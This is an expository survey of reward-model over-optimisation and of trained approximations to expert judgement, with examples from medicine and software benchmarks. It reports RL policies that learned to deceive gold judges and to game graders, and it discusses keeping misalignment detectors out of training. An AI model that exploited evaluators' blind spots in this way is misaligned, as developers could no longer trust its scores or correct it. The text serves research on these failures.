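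The same problem occurs in practice when a reward is too coarse. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes it for pass-or-fail rewards in GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each output with others written for the same prompt. If all the outputs pass or all fail, the policy learns nothing. Using a small amount of expert judgement to build a graded reward improved document retrieval by up to 6 or 7%, depending on the measure. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) points out that many good answers tie at the top of a judge's scale. The judge's written analysis may distinguish between them, but standard reinforcement learning uses only the score.

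*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) claims that training language models in this way is robust to erroneous rewards. That is plausible for random errors, which give the policy nothing to exploit because they favour no particular kind of output, but much less plausible for errors that consistently favour some outputs.

### Similar agreement, opposite results

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal error on held-out data would be equally robust to optimisation, and found weak evidence for this. A more recent experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be badly wrong. The researchers used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, scoring answers from 0 to 9, and trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of its scores.

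Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others, the reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers trained most of the reasoning judges on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and some on the scores alone. They then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against the various judges for up to 1,200 steps.

For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers and how the gold score changed in training. An agreement of 100 is perfect, and 0 is chance level.

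| Judge | Agreement before policy training | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, learned from scores alone | 85.1 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

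The agreement scores don't predict the results in the last column. The two 4B judges' agreement scores were less than a point apart, and the 14B judge with rubrics (instructions on how to grade each task) agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the best reasoning judge did. In every case, the policies eventually earned high scores from the judge they trained against. Making the non-reasoning judges larger raised the peak and delayed over-optimisation, as in the earlier experiments, but didn't prevent it.

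Policies trained with the reasoning judges improved slowly on gold scores for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then their scores shot up because they had learned to deceive the gold judge. The reasoning judges had seemed successful until the researchers read the outputs. They inspected about 100 from one policy and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target this strategy, but the judge still didn't detect it.

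The deception also worked on a second judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each model's answers with those of a reference model on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. One policy with 8 billion parameters scored 89.6%, ahead of much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5. The two policies that started from other base models did less well.

The policies succeeded by the rules of the experiment, because the target was the gold judge's verdict and they raised it. But Liu and colleagues had chosen the gold judge because it was supposed to recognise good answers, and it failed to do that once a policy had learned to deceive it.

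The split between prediction error and label error helps to explain the two outcomes. The non-reasoning judges stopped matching the gold judge on unfamiliar outputs, so the policies exploited mistakes that the gold judge didn't make. The better reasoning judges seem to have copied the gold judge's reasoning, including its blind spots, so a policy that learned to exploit them could also exploit the gold judge. Even an accurate copy of an evaluator reproduces its errors in measuring the target. If the research funder's model reproduced the panel's ratings perfectly, anything that could fool the panel would get the same wrong rating from the model.

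### Refreshing the reward model

Where the trouble is prediction error on unfamiliar outputs, developers can collect new labels on those outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for this. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the gold score becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain from refreshing is therefore βd log k. The formula assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up. Under these assumptions, each round can add as much as the first, so ten rounds would reach ten times the peak of a single round. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to stop holding beyond some number of rounds.

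Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated refreshing with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, a gold judge with 7 billion parameters labelled fresh pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but some remained after the fourth. For most methods, the gains diminished after three rounds, so the assumption that every round brings equal gains looks too optimistic.

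Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. When training instead continued from the most recent policy, it often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

### Refreshing with written feedback

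Labels from experts are scarcer than the comparisons used in ordinary RLHF. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, looked for ways to get more out of each one by using the expert's written critique as well as the score. They worked on two tasks that are hard to grade automatically:

- **Short stories:** Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert.
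- **Research plans:** Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 played the expert.

In both cases, the grader that supplied the reward started as a copy of the model it was training, so it was much weaker than the expert. Ye and Benton first measured how much each policy improved when trained directly on the expert's scores. This took around 100,000 expert grades and raised the score the expert gave by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. They call this improvement the performance gap and report the share of it that each method using fewer expert grades recovers.

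With the unadapted weak grader, the policies recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for research plans, or about 3 and 7 points. Even these figures overstate what the weak grader can achieve alone, because the researchers used the expert to choose the best stopping point. After that point, the grader's score kept rising while the expert's fell.

The main method therefore alternated between training and checking:

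1. Train the policy on the weak grader's scores for 50 steps.
2. Ask the expert to grade 100 fresh outputs. If the expert's score has not dropped significantly, go back to step 1.
3. If it has dropped, stop and collect the expert's written feedback on the policy's latest outputs.
4. Use the feedback to update the grader, then resume training.

In one version, the update changed only the grader's prompt. The expert model wrote 10 or 20 rubrics, each from ten graded examples, and the researchers combined the three whose scores best matched the expert's. Most of the expert grades were used to check for over-optimisation and to choose between prompts. Putting complete graded examples in the prompt instead mostly didn't work, though giving each story topic its own examples worked about as well as the rubrics.

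In the other version, Ye and Benton fine-tuned the grader on the expert's complete grading traces (the critique, the deliberation about the score, and the score). They updated these graders at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for the expert's score to drop. The table shows the share of the gap each method recovered and how many fewer expert grades it needed than training directly on the expert's scores.

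| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted weak grader | 8% | 39% |
| Refreshed prompts | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, smaller budgets | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, largest budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Prompting improved the grader on stories but not on research plans. New rubrics added little after the first round, perhaps because a prompt can only change a model's judgement so much. Fine-tuning changes the grader itself but needs a larger initial batch of data. With few examples, it made the grader agree less with the expert.

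The written critiques were essential. For stories, Ye and Benton also trained a grader to predict only the expert's numerical scores, using as much data as in their largest fine-tuning run. Each refresh brought the grader back into agreement with the expert, but within 200 steps the policy over-optimised against the grader and the agreement collapsed again. Graders trained on the critiques without any scores did as well as those trained on full traces with the same amount of data, and recovered about 80% of the gap. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that judges needed the gold judge's reasoning to stay reliable when policies were trained against them.

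A further test shows why fresh outputs matter. Ye and Benton used each of the graders from three successive rounds to train a new policy from scratch. All three graders agreed with the expert about equally well on the starting policy's outputs, but only those from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap. The first-round grader had learned only from the starting policy's outputs, while the later graders' training data covered the outputs that policies produce after hundreds of steps of optimisation.

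Correlation between the grader and the expert was again an unreliable warning of a fall in the expert's score. Among similar graders, those with higher correlation usually produced better policies. But the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive, and a forecast based on the direction of each training step kept predicting improvement during the fall. Ye and Benton suggest that a few faults, such as incoherence or excessive length, can cause a sudden collapse that such forecasts miss.

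The researchers tried each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data sometimes differed considerably. The 100% figures also depend on where they set the maximum. Training directly on the expert's scores eventually led to mode collapse, in which a policy's outputs become too alike, so they chose a cut-off by hand.

### Signals to hold back

Refreshing works only as well as developers can detect problems. One way to keep a reliable check is to leave some signal out of training and use it only to test the result.

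The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses an example to illustrate the benefit of keeping a test out of training. Suppose 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned AI, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains the AI to pass the test, misaligned AIs will probably learn to pass too, so an AI that passes still has only a 10% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead uses the test only after training and discards every AI that fails, half of those that pass are aligned. On average, the developer would need between five and six attempts to get a pass.

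The advantage depends on what share of methods work and how much more likely aligned AIs are to pass. If 1% of methods work and aligned AIs are only twice as likely to pass, an AI that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. One commenter objected that the methods may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another would achieve little. The developer also has to accept the first AI that passes, because trying hundreds and keeping the one with the highest score would be best-of-n sampling, which also over-optimises.

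Holding a signal back also gives up any improvement that training on it might have produced. In the example, suppose that training on the test made every AI pass and raised the share of aligned ones from 10% to 60%. The test could no longer distinguish aligned AIs from misaligned ones, but the developer would have a 60% chance of getting an aligned AI, compared with 50% from holding the test back. Training on a signal is worthwhile if the improvement in the AI outweighs the loss of the check.

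A held-back proxy is most useful when its errors are independent of the errors in the training signal. Suppose training raises a judge model's score by 1, of which 0.2 is real improvement and 0.8 is error. A held-back proxy with independent errors, measured on the same scale, would rise by only 0.2, so the developer would notice the gap. If the proxy shared three-quarters of the judge's error, it would rise by 0.8, and the developer could easily miss the problem.

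The same kind of deception worked on both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 used different instructions and compared answers instead of scoring them one at a time. This makes a second judge model a doubtful check on the first. Both models come from OpenAI, which may partly explain why the deception worked on both, but models from different companies also learn from much of the same text.

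A crude proxy's errors can be more independent because it measures something else. In one of Ye and Benton's runs, the expert's score fell sharply around step 700 because the stories had become extremely long and begun to switch languages. A word count and a language detector would probably have detected this with very little compute, even though neither measures story quality.

Building such a proxy into the training objective is less promising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The policy can exploit other weaknesses instead, and the length of its answers no longer serves as a warning of over-optimisation.

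However, crude checks miss a lot. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often a detector gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The best result was 89%, but each of the three detectors they tabulated scored below 60% on at least one task.

These results suggest optimising the model against the trained approximation, since fresh labels can correct it, and keeping a few proxies with different weaknesses out of training. Some expert ratings should also stay out of the approximation's training data. The proxies can run on every output and show when to use those held-out ratings.

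### The limits of a gold judge

Most of these experiments define a model's verdict as the target, so they leave out any difference between that verdict and what people want. Gao and colleagues describe this difference as a second source of over-optimisation that their setting does not capture. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. The reward model had learned what people approved of, but the people had misjudged what they saw.

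The gold judge may also resemble the models that imitate it more than a person would. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 and warned that correlations between reward models might prevent their results from carrying over to real settings. A policy that exploits an error shared by both models appears to improve, so a gold-judge experiment can understate over-optimisation. A model may also be more consistent than a group of people. Opus 4.1's repeated scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points out of 100, whereas human experts may disagree about what makes a story good.

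Failures in these experiments are therefore more informative than successes. If a grader trained only on scores breaks down within 200 steps when the expert is a model with a fixed prompt, it probably won't do better with human experts, who are harder to predict. But a policy that recovers 100% of the gap has only been shown to score well with Opus. It may write better stories, or it may have learned to produce what Opus overrates, as the policies of Liu and colleagues did with their gold judge. Graders fitted to human experts would avoid relying on a model's judgement, though people can be fooled too. A cheaper first check would be to have people read a few hundred stories from before and after training, without knowing which are which.

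## Experiments in predicting expert judgement

In most of the training experiments above, a language model played the expert. Other projects have tried to predict what particular people would conclude after careful thought, using either trained models or other people as the predictors.

### Predicting many evaluations and carrying out a few

In prediction-augmented evaluation, an organisation collects predictions of how a trusted evaluator would judge many items. The evaluator then judges a few items chosen at random, and the organisation rewards the predictors for their accuracy on those items. It uses the predictions for the rest.

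Suppose the research funder's panel has 400 hours. It could spend 4 hours on each of 100 papers, or it could spend 40 hours on each of 10 while predictors estimate what the panel would have concluded about the other 90 after 40 hours each. The second plan introduces prediction error for those 90 papers, but more thorough reading should reduce the label error.

Random selection means that predictors can't tell which papers the panel will read, so they have a reason to be accurate about all of them. Suppose a predictor thinks there is a probability p that the panel would rate a paper 3 or higher, and reports a probability q. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the score is log q if the panel does so and log(1 − q) if it doesn't. If the panel reads each paper with probability π, the expected score is

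π × [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

This is highest when q = p, whatever the value of π, so honest reporting is still optimal even if the panel reads very few papers. A small π does weaken the incentive, so a funder that evaluates one paper in ten has to multiply the reward per evaluated paper by ten to keep predictors equally motivated.

The argument fails if π depends on the prediction. If the panel read only the papers with the best predictions, a predictor who knew nothing about a paper could call it bad and never be checked. Similarly, a model trained on the panel's ratings would get no corrections on good papers that it had underrated. The funder can still check some papers more often than others if every paper has some chance of selection and the funder divides each reward by that chance. The random sample also provides the labels that prediction-powered inference needs to correct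 the average prediction.

*Human in the counterfactual loop* describes a similar design for supervising automated systems that trade assets or operate machinery. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it predicts the person's answer and acts on the prediction. It consults a person only at random, perhaps once in 100,000 times, and acts on its prediction even then. Any failure must then come from a wrong prediction (prediction error) or from a mistake the person would also have made (label error).

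*Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (Christiano, 2016) proposed training a model to predict a trusted moderator's verdicts on online comments. The moderator judges a small number of comments, and the model predicts the verdicts on the rest with the help of readers' votes. The votes are proxies, but the model's output is a trained approximation because its labels are the moderator's verdicts.

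Using votes as inputs makes the model open to attack. Someone could create several accounts and have them vote in a fixed pattern on comments that the moderator is sure to hide. Once the model has learned to predict "hide" from this pattern, the attacker can use it on any comment they dislike. Further checks by the moderator would eventually correct the model, but slowly if the checks are rare.

### Quick judgements as a guide to slow ones

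In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to supplement a small number of careful judgements, which are expensive to collect, with many quick ones. More than 800 people gave about 25,000 probability judgements on two tasks. One was to compare quantities without looking them up, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. The other was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, with the help of online research. In the first task, the proxy was the answer people gave within 15 seconds, and the target was their answer after another minute and then another three minutes to revise it.

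Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset was not much use for its purpose. Slow judgements were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the researchers had expected. They also found it hard to distinguish differences between people from noise, so algorithms couldn't use one person's answers to predict a similar person's. Giving people more time is also only a proxy for getting them to think carefully, and because they could finish early, some "slow" judgements may have taken only 30 seconds.

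### Forecasting a researcher's conclusions

*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a 2019 experiment that used people as the predictors. The evaluator was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the factual claims in books. She picked ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution. One was that Britain's legal climate had favoured industrialisation more than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on an initial estimate of how likely each claim was to be true.

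Forecasters then predicted what she would say after researching each claim for about 45 minutes. She drew eight of the ten claims at random and spent a total of six hours on them. To check her consistency, she later spent three more hours on each of two claims and reread her notes on the others after a week. Her conclusions stayed much the same.

The main group had 19 forecasters, recruited mostly through a mailing list for people interested in forecasting experiments. The average of their predictions scored about −0.5, roughly the score for assigning a 70% probability to an event that then happened. Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates scored about −4, which is like assigning the event only 5%. The forecasters therefore predicted her considered view much better than her own first impression did.

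A second group, recruited from a site for paid online tasks, also scored about −4. They worked under several disadvantages, including not knowing who would judge the claims, so the comparison doesn't show that only experienced forecasters can do this.

The organisers estimated that a prediction from the main group cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, not counting their own time. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports that each unit of resources spent on these forecasters provided 72% as much value as spending it on her. This implies that the forecasts provided about 86% as much information as her research. Forecasting would make more sense if she had no more time available, or if the organisers used fewer forecasters, since most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question.

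The result rests on eight claims, and two earlier trials with much less forecasting effort had predicted her conclusions poorly. Some of the improvement may also have little to do with knowledge. The logarithmic scoring rule penalises overconfidence heavily, and the organisers suspected that the forecasters helped mainly by adding uncertainty to her initial estimates. They also found that mixing the forecasts with a uniform distribution, which treats every answer as equally likely, would have improved them further.

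The forecasts and the verdicts were not independent either. Before reaching her conclusions, Van Nostrand read the forecasters' sources and arguments, though the organisers had removed their opinions and probabilities. A source that misled all the forecasters could have misled her in the same direction, which would have made their predictions look accurate.

*Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* defends letting the evaluator see this material. If the predictions are well calibrated, research beyond what the predictors know is as likely to move the verdict above their expectations as below them. It therefore makes their rewards more random without changing what they should predict. On this view, the evaluator's main job is to check that the predictions follow from the evidence. But an evaluator who looks only at the predictors' evidence can't discover what they all missed,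 and the argument assumes good calibration, which is one of the things an evaluation is supposed to test.

A commenter on the experiment raised the related problem that forecasters earn nothing for information the evaluator won't find, or for pointing out that she is biased. If they know she will make a mistake, they should predict it. By contrast, an employer who paid researchers for useful work could reward them for correcting the evaluator. The organisers suggested also asking forecasters for their own beliefs, and giving special attention to those who predict the evaluator accurately but disagree with her.

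High accuracy can also hide the failures that matter most. The organisers imagine forecasters who predict that a venture capitalist will reject every one of 100 start-ups. They are right 99 times, but the one investment they miss may be worth more than everything else.

### Expert ratings of philosophical arguments

For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected expert judgements on questions with no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for finding one, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. They reasoned that people who disagree about the answer to such a question can still often agree about whether an objection to a particular argument is good.

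Their dataset, later named LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contained 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Raters gave each critique an overall score from 0 to 1 and six more specific scores, such as how central the attacked point was to the text and how successfully the critique attacked it. For short texts, each rating took about 5 to 15 minutes. The raters couldn't see who or what had written a critique, although they could often guess when a language model had.

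One text contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique's objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what someone believes, but the language model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A second critique's objection is that the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to. This critique scored between 0.95 and 1.

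The raters agreed with one another fairly well. The table shows how far three of them, and GPT-5, were from Emery Cooper's first ratings of the same critiques. The gap is an average difference on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overall score usually counts for half of it.

| Rater | Critiques in common | Rater's gap from Cooper | GPT-5's gap from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
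| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

In a further test on 52 critiques, the raters compared and discussed their scores over seven to eight hours of meetings. Before the meetings, a rater's scores typically differed from the eventual average by 0.08 to 0.13, depending on the rater. Afterwards the gap was 0.06 to 0.07, and large disagreements remained on only three critiques. The gaps are somewhat smaller because the average includes each rater's own scores. Most of the large initial disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail. In at least one case, the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was but disagreed about whether its conclusion was true, which supports the reasoning behind the dataset.

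The raters were a small group who worked on or helped with the project, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, while nobody else rated more than 211. A model trained on these ratings therefore mostly learns one person's judgement, and predicting that judgement accurately would not show that it is right.

### Training a judge on the ratings

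*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an attempt to train the language model Qwen 3.6-27B to approximate these ratings. LMCA contains many scores but few written explanations, so the researchers looked for a method that needs only scores. They asked the model to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. A language model assigns a probability to each possible digit before producing one, so the researchers used the average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities, as the rating. If the model gives 60% to 7 and 40% to 8, for example, the rating is 7.4. This avoids the randomness and extra computation of having the model write out its reasoning several times.

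Training then adjusted a small set of added weights so that the probabilities formed a bell curve around the expert's rating. If r is that rating on the digit scale and p(k) is the probability the model gives to digit k, training minimises

loss = −Σ t(k) log p(k), where t(k) is proportional to exp(−(k − r)²/2σ²)

Here σ sets the width of the curve. Training penalizes the model only slightly for predicting a digit next to the expert's rating and much more for predicting a distant one, which makes sense because the expert is uncertain too. If the penalty had depended only on the average of the model's predicted digits, the model could have matched a rating of 4.5 by giving half its probability to 0 and half to 9.

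The main measure was ranking error, which compares critiques of the same text. If the model puts two critiques in the wrong order, the error is the difference between the expert's scores for them. Reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.2 gives an error of 0.7, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of 0.02. If the model ties them, the error is half the difference, and if it orders them correctly, the error is zero. An error of 0.11 therefore doesn't mean that 11% of pairs are in the wrong order. In the original tests by Cooper and colleagues, random ratings had an error of 0.173 and GPT-5 had an error of 0.080.

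Errors can be compared only roughly across studies, because they depend on the critiques and the prompt. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses a version of LMCA with 763 human-written critiques and measures a different error. It compares only models that received the same prompt.

The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained for three passes through the training data. The trained model beat the original model on the test critiques in all five splits. It closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that wrote out its reasoning, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

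Much of the improvement came from recognising worthless critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, the model gave 0.9 or higher to about 17 of the 58 written by language models (29%) and about 4 of the 42 written by people (10%). After training, it rated none of the 100 that high.

The 29% is probably higher than the rate at which the original model would overrate ordinary model-written critiques. Cooper and colleagues deliberately included some critiques that good judge models disagreed about or rated highly, so the sample contained more deceptive ones than usual.

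The fall in ranking error shows that the model learned more than just to score harshly. Harsher scoring alone would also stop bad critiques from getting top scores, but lowering every score equally wouldn't change the order of the critiques.

### Style or content

The model may have learned to recognise who wrote a critique. Model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong. A judge could therefore lower its ranking error by marking down anything that sounds like a language model. It would be using style as a proxy for quality, and would underrate good critiques once models began to write them in the same style.

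To test this, the researchers had the judge rate versions of the critiques that made the same points in different words. The trained model kept its advantage over the original model, and the ratings of individual critiques hardly changed, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from memorising particular phrases.

They also translated the critiques into Mandarin. Here the trained model did worse than the original in two of the five splits, which suggested that some of what it had learned was tied to English wording. But the researchers had probably stopped training too early. They trained a model on one of the splits for twelve epochs instead of three, and its ranking error fell in both languages:

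| Test critiques | Before training | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer run removed 52% of the original error in English and 44% in Mandarin, even though it used 262 training critiques instead of 343. This comes from a single split, but it suggests that most of the improvement doesn't depend on English wording.

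Neither test rules out cues that survive a change of wording. A rewritten or translated critique may still have about the same length, number of points and kind of objection as the original. If people tend to develop one objection in detail while models list several general ones, a judge could rely on that difference in any language without checking whether the objections are sound.

A more direct test would use pairs of critiques that look alike but differ in quality. The two replies to the Aunt Dahlia argument come close, because they open with nearly the same sentence and differ mainly in which premise they criticise. A judge that relied on style would have trouble telling them apart. Another test would measure ranking error separately for human-written and model-written critiques, so that recognising the type of author wouldn't help the judge.

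### How long a trained judge stays valid

A judge that has learned the right things may still get worse as the models it scores change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this on questions with known answers. They sorted nine language models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17 to 26% of a set of competition maths problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42 to 50%. They then trained judges to pick the correct answer from pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer by the same model. They used three base models for the judges and three training methods, making nine combinations.

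All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The judges may have been out of date, or the stronger models' mistakes may have been harder to spot. To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues also trained judges on the stronger models' answers and compared both sets of judges on the same test. The newer judges did better in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

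How much retraining helped depended on the training method. Among judges based on Llama 3.1 8B, those trained to imitate correct verdicts dropped 4.1 points on the stronger models' answers, and retraining on new data recovered only 0.3 points. Those trained to contrast correct verdicts with incorrect ones dropped 5.5 points and gained 7.0 after retraining.

Developers may not need to train a new judge from scratch each time. Using the contrasting method, Singh and colleagues trained the old judges further on the stronger models' answers. For two of the three base models, this brought the judges within a point of those trained only on the new answers. The third closed about half of a 7-point gap. Judges trained on the newer answers also remained usable on the older ones, with accuracy between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above that of the old judges.

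New questions caused larger drops in accuracy than new models did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on unseen questions than on fresh answers to questions from their training data, and the largest drop was 10.2 points. A judge tested only on familiar questions can therefore appear considerably more accurate than it will be in use.

The correct answers in these experiments were known, so the labels stayed valid even as the models changed. Expert ratings of arguments may be less stable, because a new kind of critique can raise questions the raters have never had to settle. The stronger models were not trained against the judges, so their answers were unfamiliar but not selected to exploit the judges' mistakes.

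Nobody has reported optimising a model against the conceptual reasoning judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* suggests this as the next step and expects reward hacking to be a major problem. The judge learned from scores alone and gives its rating without reasoning first. Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges led to over-optimisation, as did Ye and Benton's grader trained only on scores. Training a model against this judge would therefore probably require fresh expert ratings along the way. Ye and Benton's main method used 100 expert grades for each check, which would take a human expert 8 to 25 hours at 5 to 15 minutes per critique.

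## Deployed systems in which one substitute was taken for the other

A substitute can be accurate and still mislead people who forget what it measures. Hospitals have treated predicted costs as predicted needs, and readers of benchmarks have treated code that passes its tests as finished work. Automatic graders have marked correct answers wrong, sometimes because the answer key was wrong.

Case reports show how such mistakes happen but not how often, because people mostly write them about failures and rarely about substitutes that work tolerably well. For example, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to the GPT-4o model in about a year but examines only the one that the company had to withdraw. Their writers also have hindsight, which can make a cause look more obvious than it was.

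### Predicted costs as a measure of need

Many US health systems use an algorithm to choose patients for programmes that serve people with complex needs. One widely used algorithm predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, and the health systems treated its score as a measure of how much care the patient would need. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues reported that the score underestimated the needs of Black patients.

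Costs depend on access to care as well as on health. Suppose that fully treating one chronic condition costs $3,000 a year. Patients in group A get all the treatment they need, while patients in group B get two-thirds of what they need. A patient in group A with four conditions then costs $12,000, and so does a patient in group B with six. A model that predicts costs perfectly gives both patients the same score. If the programme admits everyone above $12,000, patients in group B have to be considerably sicker than patients in group A to get in.

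The score was therefore a trained approximation of cost but only a proxy for need. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this mismatch label bias. It is the label error described earlier, and more patient records would not have reduced it.

The developers knew that they were predicting costs, and the choice had some logic. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* points out that patients with more complex needs generally cost more. It was also known that Black Americans often have worse access to care, but someone had to connect the two facts. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists may not have realised how strongly unequal access would affect the scores, and that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment.

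Testing the model on held-out cost data could not reveal the problem, because finding it required a measure of health separate from spending. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins* gives Obermeyer and colleagues' estimate of the damage: the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help could have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, 288 would have gone to different people. This estimate seems to describe removing the whole disparity, so a model retrained on a better label might achieve only part of that increase.

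Obermeyer and colleagues later built a corrected algorithm, which *AI health literacy* describes as much fairer and more accurate. But a new label can have a milder form of the same fault. A count of diagnosed conditions, for example, misses illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre and warned that the results might not apply elsewhere. *A bias evaluation checklist* nevertheless estimates that algorithms of this kind affect decisions about tens of millions of patients.

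### Learning from patients' pain

Choosing a different label can also reveal something the standard measurement misses. Radiologists grade X-rays of arthritic knees by the damage they can see. Some groups of patients report more pain on average than others with the same grade. The cause could lie outside the knee, or the grades may leave out some of the damage.

Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict how much pain patients reported in each knee. A model trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades would have overlooked the same damage as the radiologists. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* stresses that Pierson and colleagues built their algorithm specifically to remedy health disparities.

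According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the network learned from 25,049 observations of 2,877 people. The researchers also trained it to predict 19 features that radiologists look for and tested it on 11,320 observations of another 1,295 people. *Assessing Pain Research* reports that it predicted patients' pain 61% better than traditional measures and accounted for about five times as much of the racial disparity in pain.

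The researchers measured the disparity as the difference in average pain between two groups of patients whose knees looked equally bad. Suppose one group's average pain is 10 points worse than the other's. If the gap is 9 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the grades account for 1 of the 10 points. If the gap is 5 points among patients with the same score from the network, the scores account for 5.

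The network's only input is an X-ray, so it can't learn about causes of pain that leave no trace in the image. But if the image reveals which group a patient belongs to, the network could account for the disparity without finding any damage, by predicting higher scores for the group with more pain. One way to check for this is to test whether its scores also track pain among patients of the same group.

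Whether reported pain is the target or a proxy depends on the decision. It is close to the target for a doctor who wants to relieve pain, but only a proxy for a surgeon who wants to know how worn the joint is. Reported pain also has an advantage over cost because patients can report untreated pain. *Assessing Pain Research* calls the result rather uncommon and says that machine learning usually risks maintaining or amplifying disparities, so this success is weak evidence about what a new label would do elsewhere.

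### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). As Epoch AI explains, one set of tests then checks whether the patch fixes the problem, and another checks whether everything else still works. Passing is a proxy for a good patch, since nobody fitted the tests to the judgement of the maintainers, who decide what goes into a project.

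In a March 2026 comparison, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing who or what had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, but roughly half of those weren't good enough to merge, even after adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency.

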